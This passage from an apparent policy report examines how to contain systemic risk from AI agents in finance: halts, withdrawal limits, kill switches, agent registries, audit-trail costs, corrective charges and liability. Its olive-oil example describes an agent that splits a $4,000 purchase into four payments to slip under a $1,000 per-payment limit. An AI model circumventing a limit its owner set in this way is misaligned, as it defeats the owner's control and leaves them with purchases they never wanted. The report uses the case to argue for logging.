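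Simulations could test these possibilities, but published ones that add halts to markets of language-model agents are hard to find. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an older kind of agent-based model to study nine halts in six countries during March 2020. A useful next experiment would run the same agents in three markets, one with no halt, one that halts at a known threshold and one that halts at a hidden threshold, and record which agents managed to sell in each.

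### Deposits and payments

Breeden's guardrails concern trading, and pausing payments or access to deposits would do more harm than pausing trading. A shareholder can usually wait 15 minutes, but a firm that can't reach its bank account may miss its payroll. Governments have still imposed such pauses in emergencies. In 2015 Greece closed its banks for three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day.

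A limit on withdrawals is milder than a halt. Suppose each of the invented bank's 1,000 customers could withdraw at most 10% of its $1 million a day. Even if all of them tried to leave, only $100 million would go on the first day, which the bank could pay from its cash. Withdrawals would take three days, instead of minutes, to reach the $300 million the bank can survive losing. In that time a central bank could check whether the bank was sound and lend to it. But a customer with a $150,000 payroll due that day would be $50,000 short, even if it didn't intend to join a run.

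The limit could create its own magnet effect. If it took effect only after $200 million had left the bank, an agent that saw $150 million leave would have a strong reason to withdraw everything at once. A permanent limit would remove that incentive, but businesses might then keep less money in the bank.

Banks could instead pause only the withdrawals that agents start and still let customers make withdrawals by hand. That would spare most payrolls, but it would require banks to distinguish agents from customers, which Barr says they already struggle to do.

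### Who would hold the switch

The US market-wide halt triggers automatically at thresholds that exchanges and regulators agreed on in advance. A kill switch for faulty models would probably need a person to decide when to use it. An exchange could judge from the orders on its own market, but it may not know which model produced them. A developer could stop its model everywhere at once, but it can't see its customers' holdings. It would also lose revenue and perhaps face claims from operators whose agents were working well, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence while other people's losses grow.

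A financial regulator has less reason to wait, but its authority may not reach the developer. In Britain, the Treasury can partly address this by designating a supplier to the financial sector as a "critical third party", which brings it under financial regulators' oversight. In an April letter to a parliamentary committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) wrote that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. Even with that oversight, a British regulator that stopped agents in London could push their selling to New York unless American authorities had agreed to act at the same time.

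## Agent registries and the cost of knowing who is responsible

Switching off the agents that run on a faulty model requires knowing which agents those are and who operates them. An agent registry, which links each agent to an identity and to a responsible person or firm, could hold that information. Britain has no registry of agent operators, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). If an agent there starts a payment or applies for a product, the firm receiving the request can't distinguish it from an impersonator.

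### One disputed payment

Suppose a restaurant lets an AI agent buy its supplies, with a limit of $1,000 per payment. One night the agent buys $4,000 of olive oil from a wholesaler, in four payments of $1,000. The owner disputes the bill. The agent's entry in a registry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number and a public key | Which agent sent the payments |
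| Operator | The restaurant's legal name and address | Who answers for the agent |
| Model | Name, version and date of last update | Which other agents may have the same fault |
| Permissions | Food supplies, up to $1,000 per payment | Whether the agent was allowed to pay |
| Incident contact | A phone number that someone always answers | Who can stop the agent |

The wholesaler's bank would start with the identifier attached to each payment. It would then check each payment's digital signature, which only someone with the agent's secret key can produce, against the public key in the registry. After confirming that the signatures matched, the bank would look up the permissions in force that night and find that each payment was within the limit. The agent's log would show that the agent had misread a stock count, decided to buy $4,000 of oil, run into the limit and split the order.

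The agent was genuine and had authority for every payment, yet it did something its owner never wanted. Identity, authority and conduct need separate checks because each can fail on its own. A thief who has copied the key will pass the signature check. A genuine agent may still be using a permission that its owner cancelled yesterday. Without a log, nobody could tell one split order from four separate ones. According to Barr, the US banks that found agents in customers' accounts could not confirm the agents' identity, authority or conduct.

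Existing rules mostly assume that a person approves each transaction as it happens. Mills points out that British open banking, which lets customers share their bank data with other companies, requires someone to click "approve", but an agent may act weeks after receiving its instructions. The agent may also rely on an outside model, a data supplier, a wallet provider and other agents. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, therefore asks both whether someone authorised the account and whether every economically important step stayed within the owner's mandate.

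The log is the hardest part to arrange because it is far larger than the registry entry, and because whoever keeps it, in this case the restaurant or its software supplier, is also a party to the dispute.

### Proposals and early systems

Alan Chan and colleagues have made some of the most detailed proposals. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance of a system, not only the model, an identifier linked to information such as past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds ways to certify what an agent can do, report incidents and reverse an agent's actions.

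In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, Hadfield (2024) proposes compulsory registration, with an accountable person or firm behind every agent, as in the arrangement that Hadfield and Koh later discussed. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, as a bank checks a company's before opening an account. Hadfield argues that even a traceable agent may escape the law if tracing is expensive. If it costs $5,000 to find out who ran an agent that took $4,000, the victim will probably give up. Hadfield also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, so the two proposals are not independent.

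Copies complicate any agent registry, because an operator can run 1,000 copies of an agent in the morning and delete them by lunchtime. Hadfield replies that the law often draws artificial boundaries, for instance by requiring a business to dissolve formally before it disappears. Checking the operator once and letting it issue numbers to its own agents would probably be cheapest. If an identity check costs $20, checking each of the 1,000 copies would cost $20,000.

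Companies are already developing ways to identify agents and check their authority, without waiting for a law. Mills describes one group of systems for payments and shopping and another for managing identities inside businesses, and finds that the two groups don't work with each other. Visa and Mastercard are piloting agent payments, and Stripe and OpenAI have developed a protocol for purchases by agents. In Visa's version, a shop can check an agent's signature against a directory of approved agents. Google's payment protocol focuses on the agent's authority, using mandates that the customer signs digitally. Among standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force is working on signatures that let a website recognise a bot, and the US agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026.

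Blockchain developers have proposed ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents' identities, reputations and test results. Anyone can create an entry, so users can check that the same key still controls an agent but not who owns the key. In August 2026, Gong judged that the projects did not yet form a coherent financial architecture.

For UK retail finance, Mills recommends that the FCA consider leading a framework for authorising and identifying agents and holding them accountable. The FCA could develop a separate agent protocol, add agent standards to Open Finance (a planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance and other products), work with international bodies, or join other UK regulators in a protocol for the whole economy. Mills prefers Open Finance but acknowledges that it may mature more slowly than firms adopt agents. Mills would build on existing rules and add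 standards on identity and mandates, a less demanding approach than Hadfield's compulsory register. The FCA's board and executives will decide what to adopt.

### What earlier identifiers cost and achieved

When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, other firms and supervisors struggled to work out which of its many companies owed them money. Governments responded with the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies and funds. The holder usually pays less than $100 a year, and anyone can look up the code for free.

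Registrations rose sharply around January 2018 because EU rules began to require the code for trading in many markets. But a 2019 Financial Stability Board review found that only 2% to 7% of eligible entities in its member countries had one. Many holders also let their annual renewal lapse. An agent's entry could go out of date much faster than a company's, because an operator can change its model in an afternoon.

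The EU has also required labels on algorithmic orders since 2018. A firm must tell the exchange which algorithm or person made the investment decision and which one executed it. This should be fairly cheap, since exchanges record every order anyway, and the labels let a regulator collect all the orders from one program. But each firm chooses its own codes. If two banks label the same commercial program differently, a regulator looking for common exposure would miss the connection. The labels also don't prevent bad orders. Citigroup's mistaken sale in 2022 went through European exchanges that already required them.

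The closest precedent for a full record of what agents did is the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in American shares and options. The SEC ordered exchanges to build it in response to the 2010 flash crash, according to *Government in the Dark* by SIFMA, the brokers' trade association. Exchanges and brokers now report each day's orders by 8 a.m. the next day. The system links every step of an order, and regulators receive the corrected records by the sixth day.

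That is much faster than the three months it took to combine the records in 2010, but too slow to help stop a bank run that lasts minutes. The database also excludes futures, so it would still not include the large order of 6 May 2010.

The CAT has cost far more than planned. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the original estimate of $55.8 million a year with an initial 2025 budget of over $248 million. Later savings, partly from cheaper storage and less processing, brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. These figures exclude what brokers spend preparing their own reports.

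Much of the overrun came from traffic. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion in 2024. A million records would have cost about $3.80 at the original estimates, compared with about $1.60 if the first 2025 budget is divided by the 2024 volume. The system therefore cost less per record than estimated, but more than four times the estimate in total.

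Mills notes that Alipay's payment system in China handled 120 million transactions started by agents in one week of February 2026. Anyone budgeting for a central log of agents' actions should expect traffic to grow well beyond today's level, especially if operators can send additional messages for free.

### Objections to a registry

A central list of who runs which agent, and what each may spend, would be valuable to thieves and to governments that want to watch people. The CAT provoked this objection too. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that the head of the American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". A data lapse at the SEC strengthened the complaint.

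The SEC responded by removing personal details from the trade-tracking system, which since January 2026 no longer has to collect customers' names or addresses. Regulators can still follow one customer's trades through a code and ask the broker who the customer is. An agent registry could work this way, with a code in the shared record and the name at the operator's bank. This would slow investigations, because the investigator would need a separate request to match the code to the name.

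A registry would also miss people who avoid it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run an agent at home, where no developer could see it or switch it off. Under Hadfield's duty to check, a bank or exchange would still catch such an agent and could refuse to deal with it, much as European firms refuse trades for clients without an entity identifier. This works only where there is a gatekeeper. On blockchain markets, as Gong explains, software can already trade from its own address without opening an account. An agent can also pose as a person by using its owner's password.

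False and rented identities are harder to deal with. A fraudster could register a shell company, or pay a student $100 to be the named operator. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to make identity checks cheaper, but they also list hiding one's identity among the reasons for using an agent. The comparison with company registers is only partly reassuring, because Britain's register accepted directors' names for years without verifying them, and compulsory identity checks began only in November 2025.

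Making the named operator liable for everything the agent does would discourage people with something to lose from lending their names. It wouldn't deter a student with no savings, and a victim who used the register to find and sue that student would recover no money.

The checks would cost small operators more relative to their gains. Mills expects the competing private schemes to favour large incumbents, because a small firm must satisfy each scheme's rules separately. If four payment networks each charged $300 to approve an operator, a café whose agent saves it $1,000 a year would lose money by joining all four. A common registry that every network accepted would mostly remove this problem, provided its own requirements stayed light.

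A registry can't settle how to divide blame among the people it lists. In the olive oil case, the wholesaler learns that the restaurant is responsible for the agent. The restaurant may blame its software supplier for allowing split orders, and the supplier may blame a model update. The log would help a court decide, but the court would still need a rule for sharing the loss. In the invented bank run, even perfect records would not identify a wrongdoer.

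A registry could help that bank more before the run. If the entries showed that 700 of the 1,000 agents used the same model and could withdraw everything without approval, the bank could hold more cash or ask its customers to set limits. The model and permissions fields may matter more for systemic stability than the operator's name, but operators have the least reason to keep those fields up to date.

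### Who pays for the register

An accurate registry entry mainly helps people other than the agent's operator. If a restaurant's agent buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler, its bank and the supervisor benefit from knowing who runs the agent, which the restaurant already knows. One user's lookup doesn't prevent another's, so free access makes sense, but it also lets everyone who consults the registry avoid paying for it. A charge for each lookup would raise money but discourage the checks that make the registry useful. Voluntary take-up of the legal entity identifier is low, roughly as free-rider models predict.

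Suppose a registry costs $20 million a year and lists 100,000 operators, whose agents pay out $100 billion in total. Of this, one café's agent pays out $5,000 and one bank's agents pay out $1 billion.

| Funding | The café pays | The bank pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $200 | $200 | Small operators may stay unregistered |
| Levy of 0.02% on payments | $1 | $200,000 | Large operators may fight it or move payments elsewhere |
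| General taxation | No separate charge | No separate charge | People without agents pay, and politicians can cut the budget |

A levy seems the fairest of these, since operators whose agents move more money generally have more to gain from a trustworthy system. It would cover only the cost of keeping records, not the harm that agents cause. The CAT's history suggests that control over spending matters as much as the funding formula.

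The exchanges run the CAT and approve its budget. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, complains that four groups of exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no vote and sit only on an advisory committee. Yet under the SEC's 2023 funding plan, the exchanges could avoid paying for the spending they approved. The Eleventh Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, observed that they could pass their entire share of the costs to brokers.

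Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and the American Securities Association sued. In July 2025 the court found the plan "arbitrary and capricious" but paused its ruling so that the SEC could reconsider how to divide the costs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Wins Case Over SEC Audit Trail Funding* (2025). The American Securities Association (2025) said the decision had prevented "a tax hike on every American investor" who trades shares. The exchanges kept the system running on reserves they had collected.

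In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement. For each trade, the exchange side, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third. Under the 2026 budget, the exchange side would pay about $52 million and brokers about $104 million. Exchanges can't pass on their third as a separate charge, though they can try to recover it through other fees. Brokers' payments under this model end in March 2028. The same two opponents sued again within about a week, and in July the Eleventh Circuit refused to suspend the plan (*American Securities Association v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2026).

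On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the system and pay for it with money that Congress approves. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and FINRA among the supporters of such funding. SIFMA also supports it, and SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* attributes the cost overruns to the existing funding and governance. Agreement is easier when each party expects to stop paying for the system directly.

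If Congress added $156 million to the SEC's budget for the CAT, investors would presumably still pay most of it through fees on trading. US law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges, which charge brokers, who charge their customers. But Congress and the SEC would have a stronger reason to control costs, since the spending would appear in the SEC's own budget.

It would also expose the system to budget cuts. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure funding before it takes control of the trade-tracking system, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). A registry of AI agents would face the same risk. After several years without a crash, legislators might see little reason to keep paying for it, even though investigators can't collect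 the missing records after a crash.

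## Charges on agents for the risk they add

Unlike a levy that pays for a registry, a corrective charge gives operators a reason to make their agents safer, because the fee equals the expected harm that an action imposes on others. Economists also call this charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920.

Suppose an operator decides what value of shares its trading agents may hold. Holding $x million earns the operator 100x − 5x² thousand dollars a year, so each extra million earns less than the one before. Each million also adds $40,000 a year to other people's expected losses, because the agents would sell in a crisis and push prices down.

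When the operator holds $x million, each extra million adds 100 − 10x thousand dollars to its gain. The operator keeps adding until this extra gain reaches zero, at $10 million. Each extra million also causes other people to lose $40,000, so someone who counted those losses would stop at $6 million, where the extra gain has fallen to $40,000. If the operator must pay a charge of $40,000 per million, it also stops at $6 million.

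| Charge per million | Holding | Operator's gain before the charge | Others' expected loss | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| $20,000 | $8 million | $480,000 | $320,000 | $160,000 |
| $40,000 | $6 million | $420,000 | $240,000 | $180,000 |
| $80,000 | $2 million | $180,000 | $80,000 | $100,000 |

The right charge equals the extra harm from one more unit of activity, measured at the efficient level. In this example, charging half that amount achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement, while charging twice that amount is no better than charging nothing. Operators would probably oppose even the right charge, since the operator in this example would keep $180,000 after paying it, compared with $500,000 without it.

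In the invented bank run, the charge would be a 20% fee on withdrawals made after the bank's cash is gone. A customer who withdrew $1 million would receive $800,000, and the bank would sell $1 million of assets to cover the withdrawal instead of $1.25 million. Customers who stayed would lose nothing, so their agents would have no reason to run. But a customer who needed the money for payroll that day would lose $200,000. The first hundred customers to withdraw would pay no fee, so agents whose owners might soon need cash would still hurry to be among them.

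### Two ways to estimate the harm

In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, which first circulated in 2010, Viral Acharya, Lasse Pedersen, Thomas Philippon and Matthew Richardson proposed measuring a firm's contribution to systemic risk by how much capital it would lack, on average, in a crisis that left the whole financial system short of capital. They would charge each firm for the losses that government guarantees would have to cover if it failed, plus its share of the expected cost of a crisis.

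Suppose two trading firms each need $50 million of capital. In a crisis, firm A would have $30 million left and firm B $45 million, so they would be short by $20 million and $5 million. If the chance of a crisis is 2% a year, and each missing dollar costs the rest of the economy $3, the second part of the charge is $1.2 million for A and $300,000 for B. Even if the two firms are equally likely to fail in an ordinary year, A pays more because it loses more when everyone else is losing too.

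Crises are rare, so Acharya and colleagues estimate a firm's capital shortfall in a crisis from its borrowing and from how its shares perform on the market's worst 5% of days. AI agents have no share price. A supervisor could use their trading losses on those days instead, but most agents have traded on very few of them.

Poledna and Thurner (2014), in *Elimination of systemic risk in financial networks*, object that such measures don't directly trace how one failure causes the next. They use the network of debts between banks. If V is the banks' total economic value, pᵢ is the chance that bank i fails, and Rᵢ is the share of V that its failure would put at risk, then

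expected systemic loss = V × (p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …).

The charge on a new loan is a fraction ζ of the increase in this expected loss, or zero if the loan doesn't increase it. Suppose V is €1 billion and the borrower has a 1% chance of failing. Borrowing from a lender that owes money to many other banks raises the borrower's R from 5% to 8%, which adds €300,000 to the expected loss. Borrowing the same sum from a less indebted lender raises R to only 5.5%, which adds €50,000. In Austrian data, loans of the same size could differ a thousandfold in the risk they added.

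Poledna and Thurner tested the charge in a simulated economy with 20 banks, 100 firms and 1,300 households, run 10,000 times under each rule. Without a charge, a chain of failures could reach all 20 banks. With ζ at 2%, the longest chains were less than half that size, and total lending hardly changed. A flat tax of 0.2% on every loan between banks cut lending sharply but left the chains about as long as they were without a charge. *Incentivizing Resilience in Financial Networks* (2016), a follow-up, derives a similar result mathematically.

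At 2% of the expected harm, the charge in the loan example would be €6,000 or €1,000. A small difference in price was enough to redirect borrowers in the simulation because they could often get the same loan from a safer lender. Charging the full expected harm made the system safer still but greatly reduced lending, which Poledna and Thurner count as damage to the economy. In Pigou's theory, however, the charge is meant to cause some reduction, and the simulation doesn't show whether the lost loans were worth more than the risk they would have added.

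A central bank would need an up-to-date record of every debt to quote these charges. Poledna and Thurner consider the computing trivial and note that Mexico's central bank already records transactions in real time. But debts are only one way agents can harm one another. The measure would need to be extended to cover forced sales of shared assets, and it does not capture the risk from a faulty model that many agents use.

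### Charging traders by the message

In April 2012, Canada and Italy each began charging traders for sending large numbers of messages to the market. The results show how traders respond to such charges and who bears the cost, although neither charge was based on an estimate of systemic risk.

IIROC, the Canadian body that supervises trading, used to recover its costs only through fees on trades. To pay for its computer systems, it added a fee of about 0.022 cents for each message, including orders, changes and cancellations. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that the number of messages fell by about 30% from March to April. About 82% of the messages came from 94 of some 3,500 trader accounts.

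Those 94 accounts mostly acted as market makers. They updated their offers less often, so the offers were more likely to be out of date when somebody accepted them, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. The wider gap added about 35 cents to the cost of a $10,000 trade.

Large institutions paid the wider gap when they accepted other traders' offers, but their overall returns within the day didn't change. Small investors paid no significant extra cost when they accepted offers. But they did nearly half their trading by posting their own, and better-informed traders now took advantage of those offers more often. Small investors' returns within the day fell, even though the fee mainly targeted fast trading programs.

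The fee was small. The average account among the 94 sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. Malinova and colleagues think traders cut back partly because they couldn't predict the fee, which depended on how many messages everyone sent. The study covers only one month on each side of the change, so it can't show whether the effects lasted.

Italy's stock exchange charged firms that sent more than 100 orders for every trade they completed. A firm with 100 trades and 30,000 orders in a day paid one cent for each of the 20,000 orders above the limit, or €200. The rate rose to 2.5 cents at the highest ratios, but no firm paid more than €1,000 a day. Friederich and Payne (2015) report in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* that the average ratio fell from between 30 and 200 orders per trade to 10 or fewer, and that the fee brought in almost nothing. They suspect that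 the few firms it affected feared provoking the regulator into tougher measures more than they feared the fee. A charge can therefore change behaviour without raising much money to compensate victims.

Friederich and Payne compared shares in 51 Italian companies with shares in 51 similar companies elsewhere in the eurozone. The gap between buying and selling prices didn't change, but the amount on offer at the best prices fell by about 20%, and each trade moved the price about 45% more. The amount on offer fell across all exchanges combined, so trading hadn't simply moved from one exchange to another.

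*Curbing the Growth of Stock Trading?* (Capelle-Blancard, 2015) found that the same fee had no meaningful effect on volatility or on how easily investors could trade. Both studies found that the price gap stayed the same. Much of the disagreement may come from the data, because Capelle-Blancard used daily prices and volumes, which don't show how many shares were on offer. Neither study can show whether the fee made a crash less likely. If Friederich and Payne are right, the fee could have made a crash worse, since offers to buy were already scarce before the big sale of May 2010.

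In 2013 Italy added a 0.02% tax on orders that a program changes or cancels within half a second. The tax applies once a trader does this to more than 60% of its orders in one security, and it exempts market makers, according to Markets Media's *Volumes predicted to plummet as FTT takes hold in Europe*. Cancelling a €10,000 order could therefore cost €2, 200 times the lowest rate under the earlier fee. Italy doubled the tax to 0.04% in January 2026 (DWF's *2026 budget law key tax changes*).

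### How a charge passes to others

Whoever receives the bill can pass part of it on, and the side that can more easily cut back bears less of the charge. Suppose developers have to pay $10 a month for each agent that runs on their models, and a 1% higher price would lead developers to supply 3% more but operators to buy only 1% less. In a competitive market, operators then bear 3/(3 + 1) of the charge, or $7.50, through higher prices, and developers bear $2.50. The split would be the same if the operators received the bill.

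A charge can be passed on and still serve its purpose if the price reflects each user's risk. As Malinova and colleagues understood it, Canadian brokers passed the message fees directly to their busiest clients but charged small investors only through ordinary commissions, so a small investor saved nothing by sending fewer messages. Similarly, if a developer included a risk charge in a flat subscription, careful operators would pay for careless ones, and nobody would save money by being careful.

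### Extra capital and supervised suppliers

Instead of charging large firms, regulators can require them to keep more of their owners' money at risk. International rules require the world's most systemically important banks to hold extra capital, usually between 1% and 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets. A bank with $500 billion of such assets and a 2% requirement needs an extra $10 billion. If shareholders' money costs five percentage points more than borrowing, the requirement costs the bank $500 million a year. Unlike a tax payment, the $10 billion stays in the bank and absorbs its losses before creditors or taxpayers have to.

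Poledna and Thurner argue that a bank can't always control how important it is to the system, since it doesn't choose who buys its bonds. They also cite simulations in which extra capital reduced systemic risk only when the requirement exceeded the international standard, and this reduced lending somewhat. But regulators can set a capital requirement without pricing every loan, and a similar rule could apply to operators whose agents control very large sums.

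A bank's capital does little to keep its suppliers running. In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded that reliance on a few cloud and other critical providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw them more directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Since Breeden's April letter, Britain's Treasury has begun to designate critical third parties. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover companies in the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

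Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for AI providers to be included as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The first four offer access to AI models, but the Treasury chose them as providers of cloud and other technology services. Regulators will check that they can manage and recover from disruption. These checks may help a bank whose agents reach a model through one of these clouds. They would do less about a model that stays online and leads thousands of agents to make the same mistake.

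Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules (Pinsent Masons, *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*). They presumably pay for their own compliance. Financial firms still have to check their suppliers and plan for failures (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). Nobody has yet settled who will pay for the oversight itself. On 24 November the regulators asked for views on how to recover that cost, with replies due by 19 January 2027 (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

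Even if suppliers pay the full cost of oversight, the fee will not be a corrective charge, because it does not depend on how much risk each supplier adds. Suppose oversight costs £9 million a year, or £1 million for each of nine suppliers, and one supplier has a 1% annual chance of a failure that would cost others £5 billion. The expected harm is £50 million a year, but the supplier pays £1 million towards supervision and would owe the same amount if it halved the risk.

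### Charges inside an economy of agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose building charges and barriers into the markets where agents trade. They describe "sandbox economies", linked digital markets partly separated from the human economy. Agents could have their own currency, which operators could exchange for ordinary money only under certain rules. If an operator put $10,000 into this currency and a crash wiped out 90% of its value, the operator would lose $9,000, but the agents would have no access to its other money. The protection would weaken if banks began lending against the currency.

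The agents could also bid for scarce resources such as computing time, perhaps with equal starting budgets for each user. A winning agent would then pay for something that others wanted. But the proposal has its own free-rider problem. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single participant controls how separate such an economy is from ordinary markets. Each operator gains by connecting its agents to those markets, while everyone shares the resulting risk.

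*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, proposes explicit corrective charges. It gives the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-copies of existing entries makes every search slower and less accurate, so it would pay a fee that rises with how similar the new entries are to the existing ones. Suppose the copies add a tenth of a cent to the cost of each search, and 1,000 agents each make 100 searches a day. The harm is $100 a day, which the database's owner could measure directly. The fee would still need to vary with the purpose of the copies, since duplicates are sometimes valuable as backups.

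The proposal also includes tiny taxes on interactions between agents, which would discourage them from flooding one another with offers. Like the Canadian message fee, these taxes could also discourage useful updates. In another version, transaction costs for very active agents would rise automatically at signs of trouble, before any complete halt. This could slow a cascade, but it could also drive away buyers when sellers needed them.

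Agents taking on high-stakes tasks would also have to put down a deposit, which they would lose if an independent AI overseer found malicious or negligent behaviour. A deposit would not prevent the invented bank run, because every agent in it acted properly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development, and that the costs and risks of complex tasks are sometimes impossible to estimate in advance.

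### What to charge for, and whom to charge

Any charge needs something that regulators can count, and each option misses part of the risk.

| What regulators charge for | What it discourages | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | Running many copies | One agent may control more money than 1,000 others |
| Each message | Rapid orders and cancellations | One huge order can do more harm than many small ones |
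| Each transaction, at a flat rate | Trading in general | Some trades reduce risk |
| Each transaction, by added risk | Trades that endanger others | Faults in a shared model |
| Use of a shared model | Dependence on popular models | Operators use the same model in different ways |

A charge on shared models could discourage too many agents from relying on the same model, which message fees can't do. Suppose a market has 100,000 agents, and each model has a 1% annual chance of a fault that stops every agent using it. Suppose also that the harm to others is $1 billion times the square of the model's market share, because each agent lost does more harm when many others have stopped too. For a model with a 60% share, the expected harm is $3.6 million a year, and one more agent adds about $120. For a model with a 10% share, one more agent adds about $20. If operators were charged these amounts,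 they would pay $100 less per agent each year by choosing the less popular model. That choice would reduce the expected harm by less if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

The revenue would not match the expected harm, either. The 60,000 agents on the popular model would pay $7.2 million a year, twice the harm they are expected to cause, because each is charged for the extra harm from the last agent added, which is higher than the average harm per agent. If the money went to a compensation fund, contributions set at the right level to discourage risk would not match the fund's losses.

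In the example with the $40,000 charge, any charge below twice the right amount is better than none, so a rough estimate would do. An estimate that close may be realistic for crowded databases and websites, where owners can observe the costs, but it is much less so for contagion. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a small error in estimating how easily faults spread could make the charge wrong more than a thousandfold. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity can work better than a charge when harm rises steeply with activity and regulators are unsure what cutting back would cost. A cap on how much money agents running on one model can move without approval might therefore be more reliable than a charge.

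Deciding whether developers or operators should pay is harder when both can reduce the risk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, while users know their own plans but may not know the models' weaknesses. They would keep the regulated user primarily responsible and give other companies a share of the responsibility that reflects their contribution, knowledge and control.

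However, dividing the charge between developers and operators weakens each one's incentive to prevent harm. If either could prevent a $1 million loss, and each would have to pay only half of it, neither would spend $600,000 on prevention. If each had to pay the full amount, both would have enough reason to take care, but the total charge would be twice the harm, and people would use agents too little. A workable compromise might charge developers for faults that affect all their customers, and operators for the risks they choose, such as borrowing or giving agents access to more money.

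A charge can also push activity elsewhere. Poledna and Thurner say that their tax would need worldwide adoption to prevent free riding, and Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements to prevent safe havens for agents. Italy's 2013 tax on share trading partly avoids the problem because it applies to shares in companies with registered offices in Italy, wherever the buyer, seller or exchange is. Capelle-Blancard contrasts this with Sweden's tax in the 1980s, which drove trading abroad. But Coelho (2014), in *Dodging Robin Hood*, found that investors changed when they traded and switched between trading platforms and financial products to avoid the French and Italian taxes. High-frequency traders responded by far the most strongly.

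A charge on agents would be harder to avoid if it were based on the asset they trade or the bank account they use rather than on where their software runs. An operator can move an agent to a server in another country within minutes, but can't move money out of a British bank without the bank seeing the withdrawal. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the bank or exchange may be the only place to collect the charge.

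## Liability, insurance and loss-sharing pools

A corrective charge works only if someone can estimate the harm in advance. Liability applies after people have lost money and requires whoever caused the loss to repay them. This suits cases where a single faulty agent caused the loss, but when many agents cause a loss together, a court may not be able to identify a cause.

### Five sellers and no culprit

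Suppose five operators' agents each sell a block of shares in the same minute, and the sales cause a crash that costs other investors $10 million. Any three of the sales would have been enough to cause it. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's action. If any one operator had held back, the other four sales would still have caused the crash, so by this test none of the five operators caused it.

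The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on wrongful injury, discusses a similar case in which three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a cliff and push it over, though any two of them would have been enough. The Restatement treats all three as causes, because each belonged to a group whose combined push was sufficient. By that reasoning, all five sales caused the crash. But the three people were careless, whereas selling shares is normally lawful and sensible.

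If a court held the five operators responsible, it could divide the $10 million in several ways. Under joint and several liability, the investors could sue any one operator for the full sum, and that operator would have to pursue the other four for their shares. If two of the five had no money, the investors would still recover in full, but the other three would cover the shortfall, paying about $3.3 million each instead of $2 million.

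Another method divides the loss by market share. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't tell whose pills her mother had taken. California's Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold, with each paying in proportion to its sales. Over many such cases, a company with 20% of sales would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done.

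The exchange's records show who sold during the crash, but the crash would have happened without any one of those sales. It is also unclear whether an operator's liability should depend on its share of agents or its share of sales, since an operator might run 1% of the market's agents and account for 30% of sales in the minute of the crash.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, measures how often each sale would have caused the crash if the five sales had happened in every possible order. The third sale always causes the crash, and each operator comes third in a fifth of the orders, so each pays $2 million of the $10 million loss. If one operator sells twice as much as each of the others, and the crash still takes the equivalent of three ordinary sales, the large sale causes the crash whenever it comes second or third, which is 40% of the time. That operator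 pays $4 million and the others pay $1.5 million each. Dividing the loss by volume would give about $3.3 million and $1.7 million.

To use this method, a court needs to know which combinations of sales would have caused a crash. Nobody has that information for a real market. After the crash of May 2010, experts disagreed for years about the effect of one large order.

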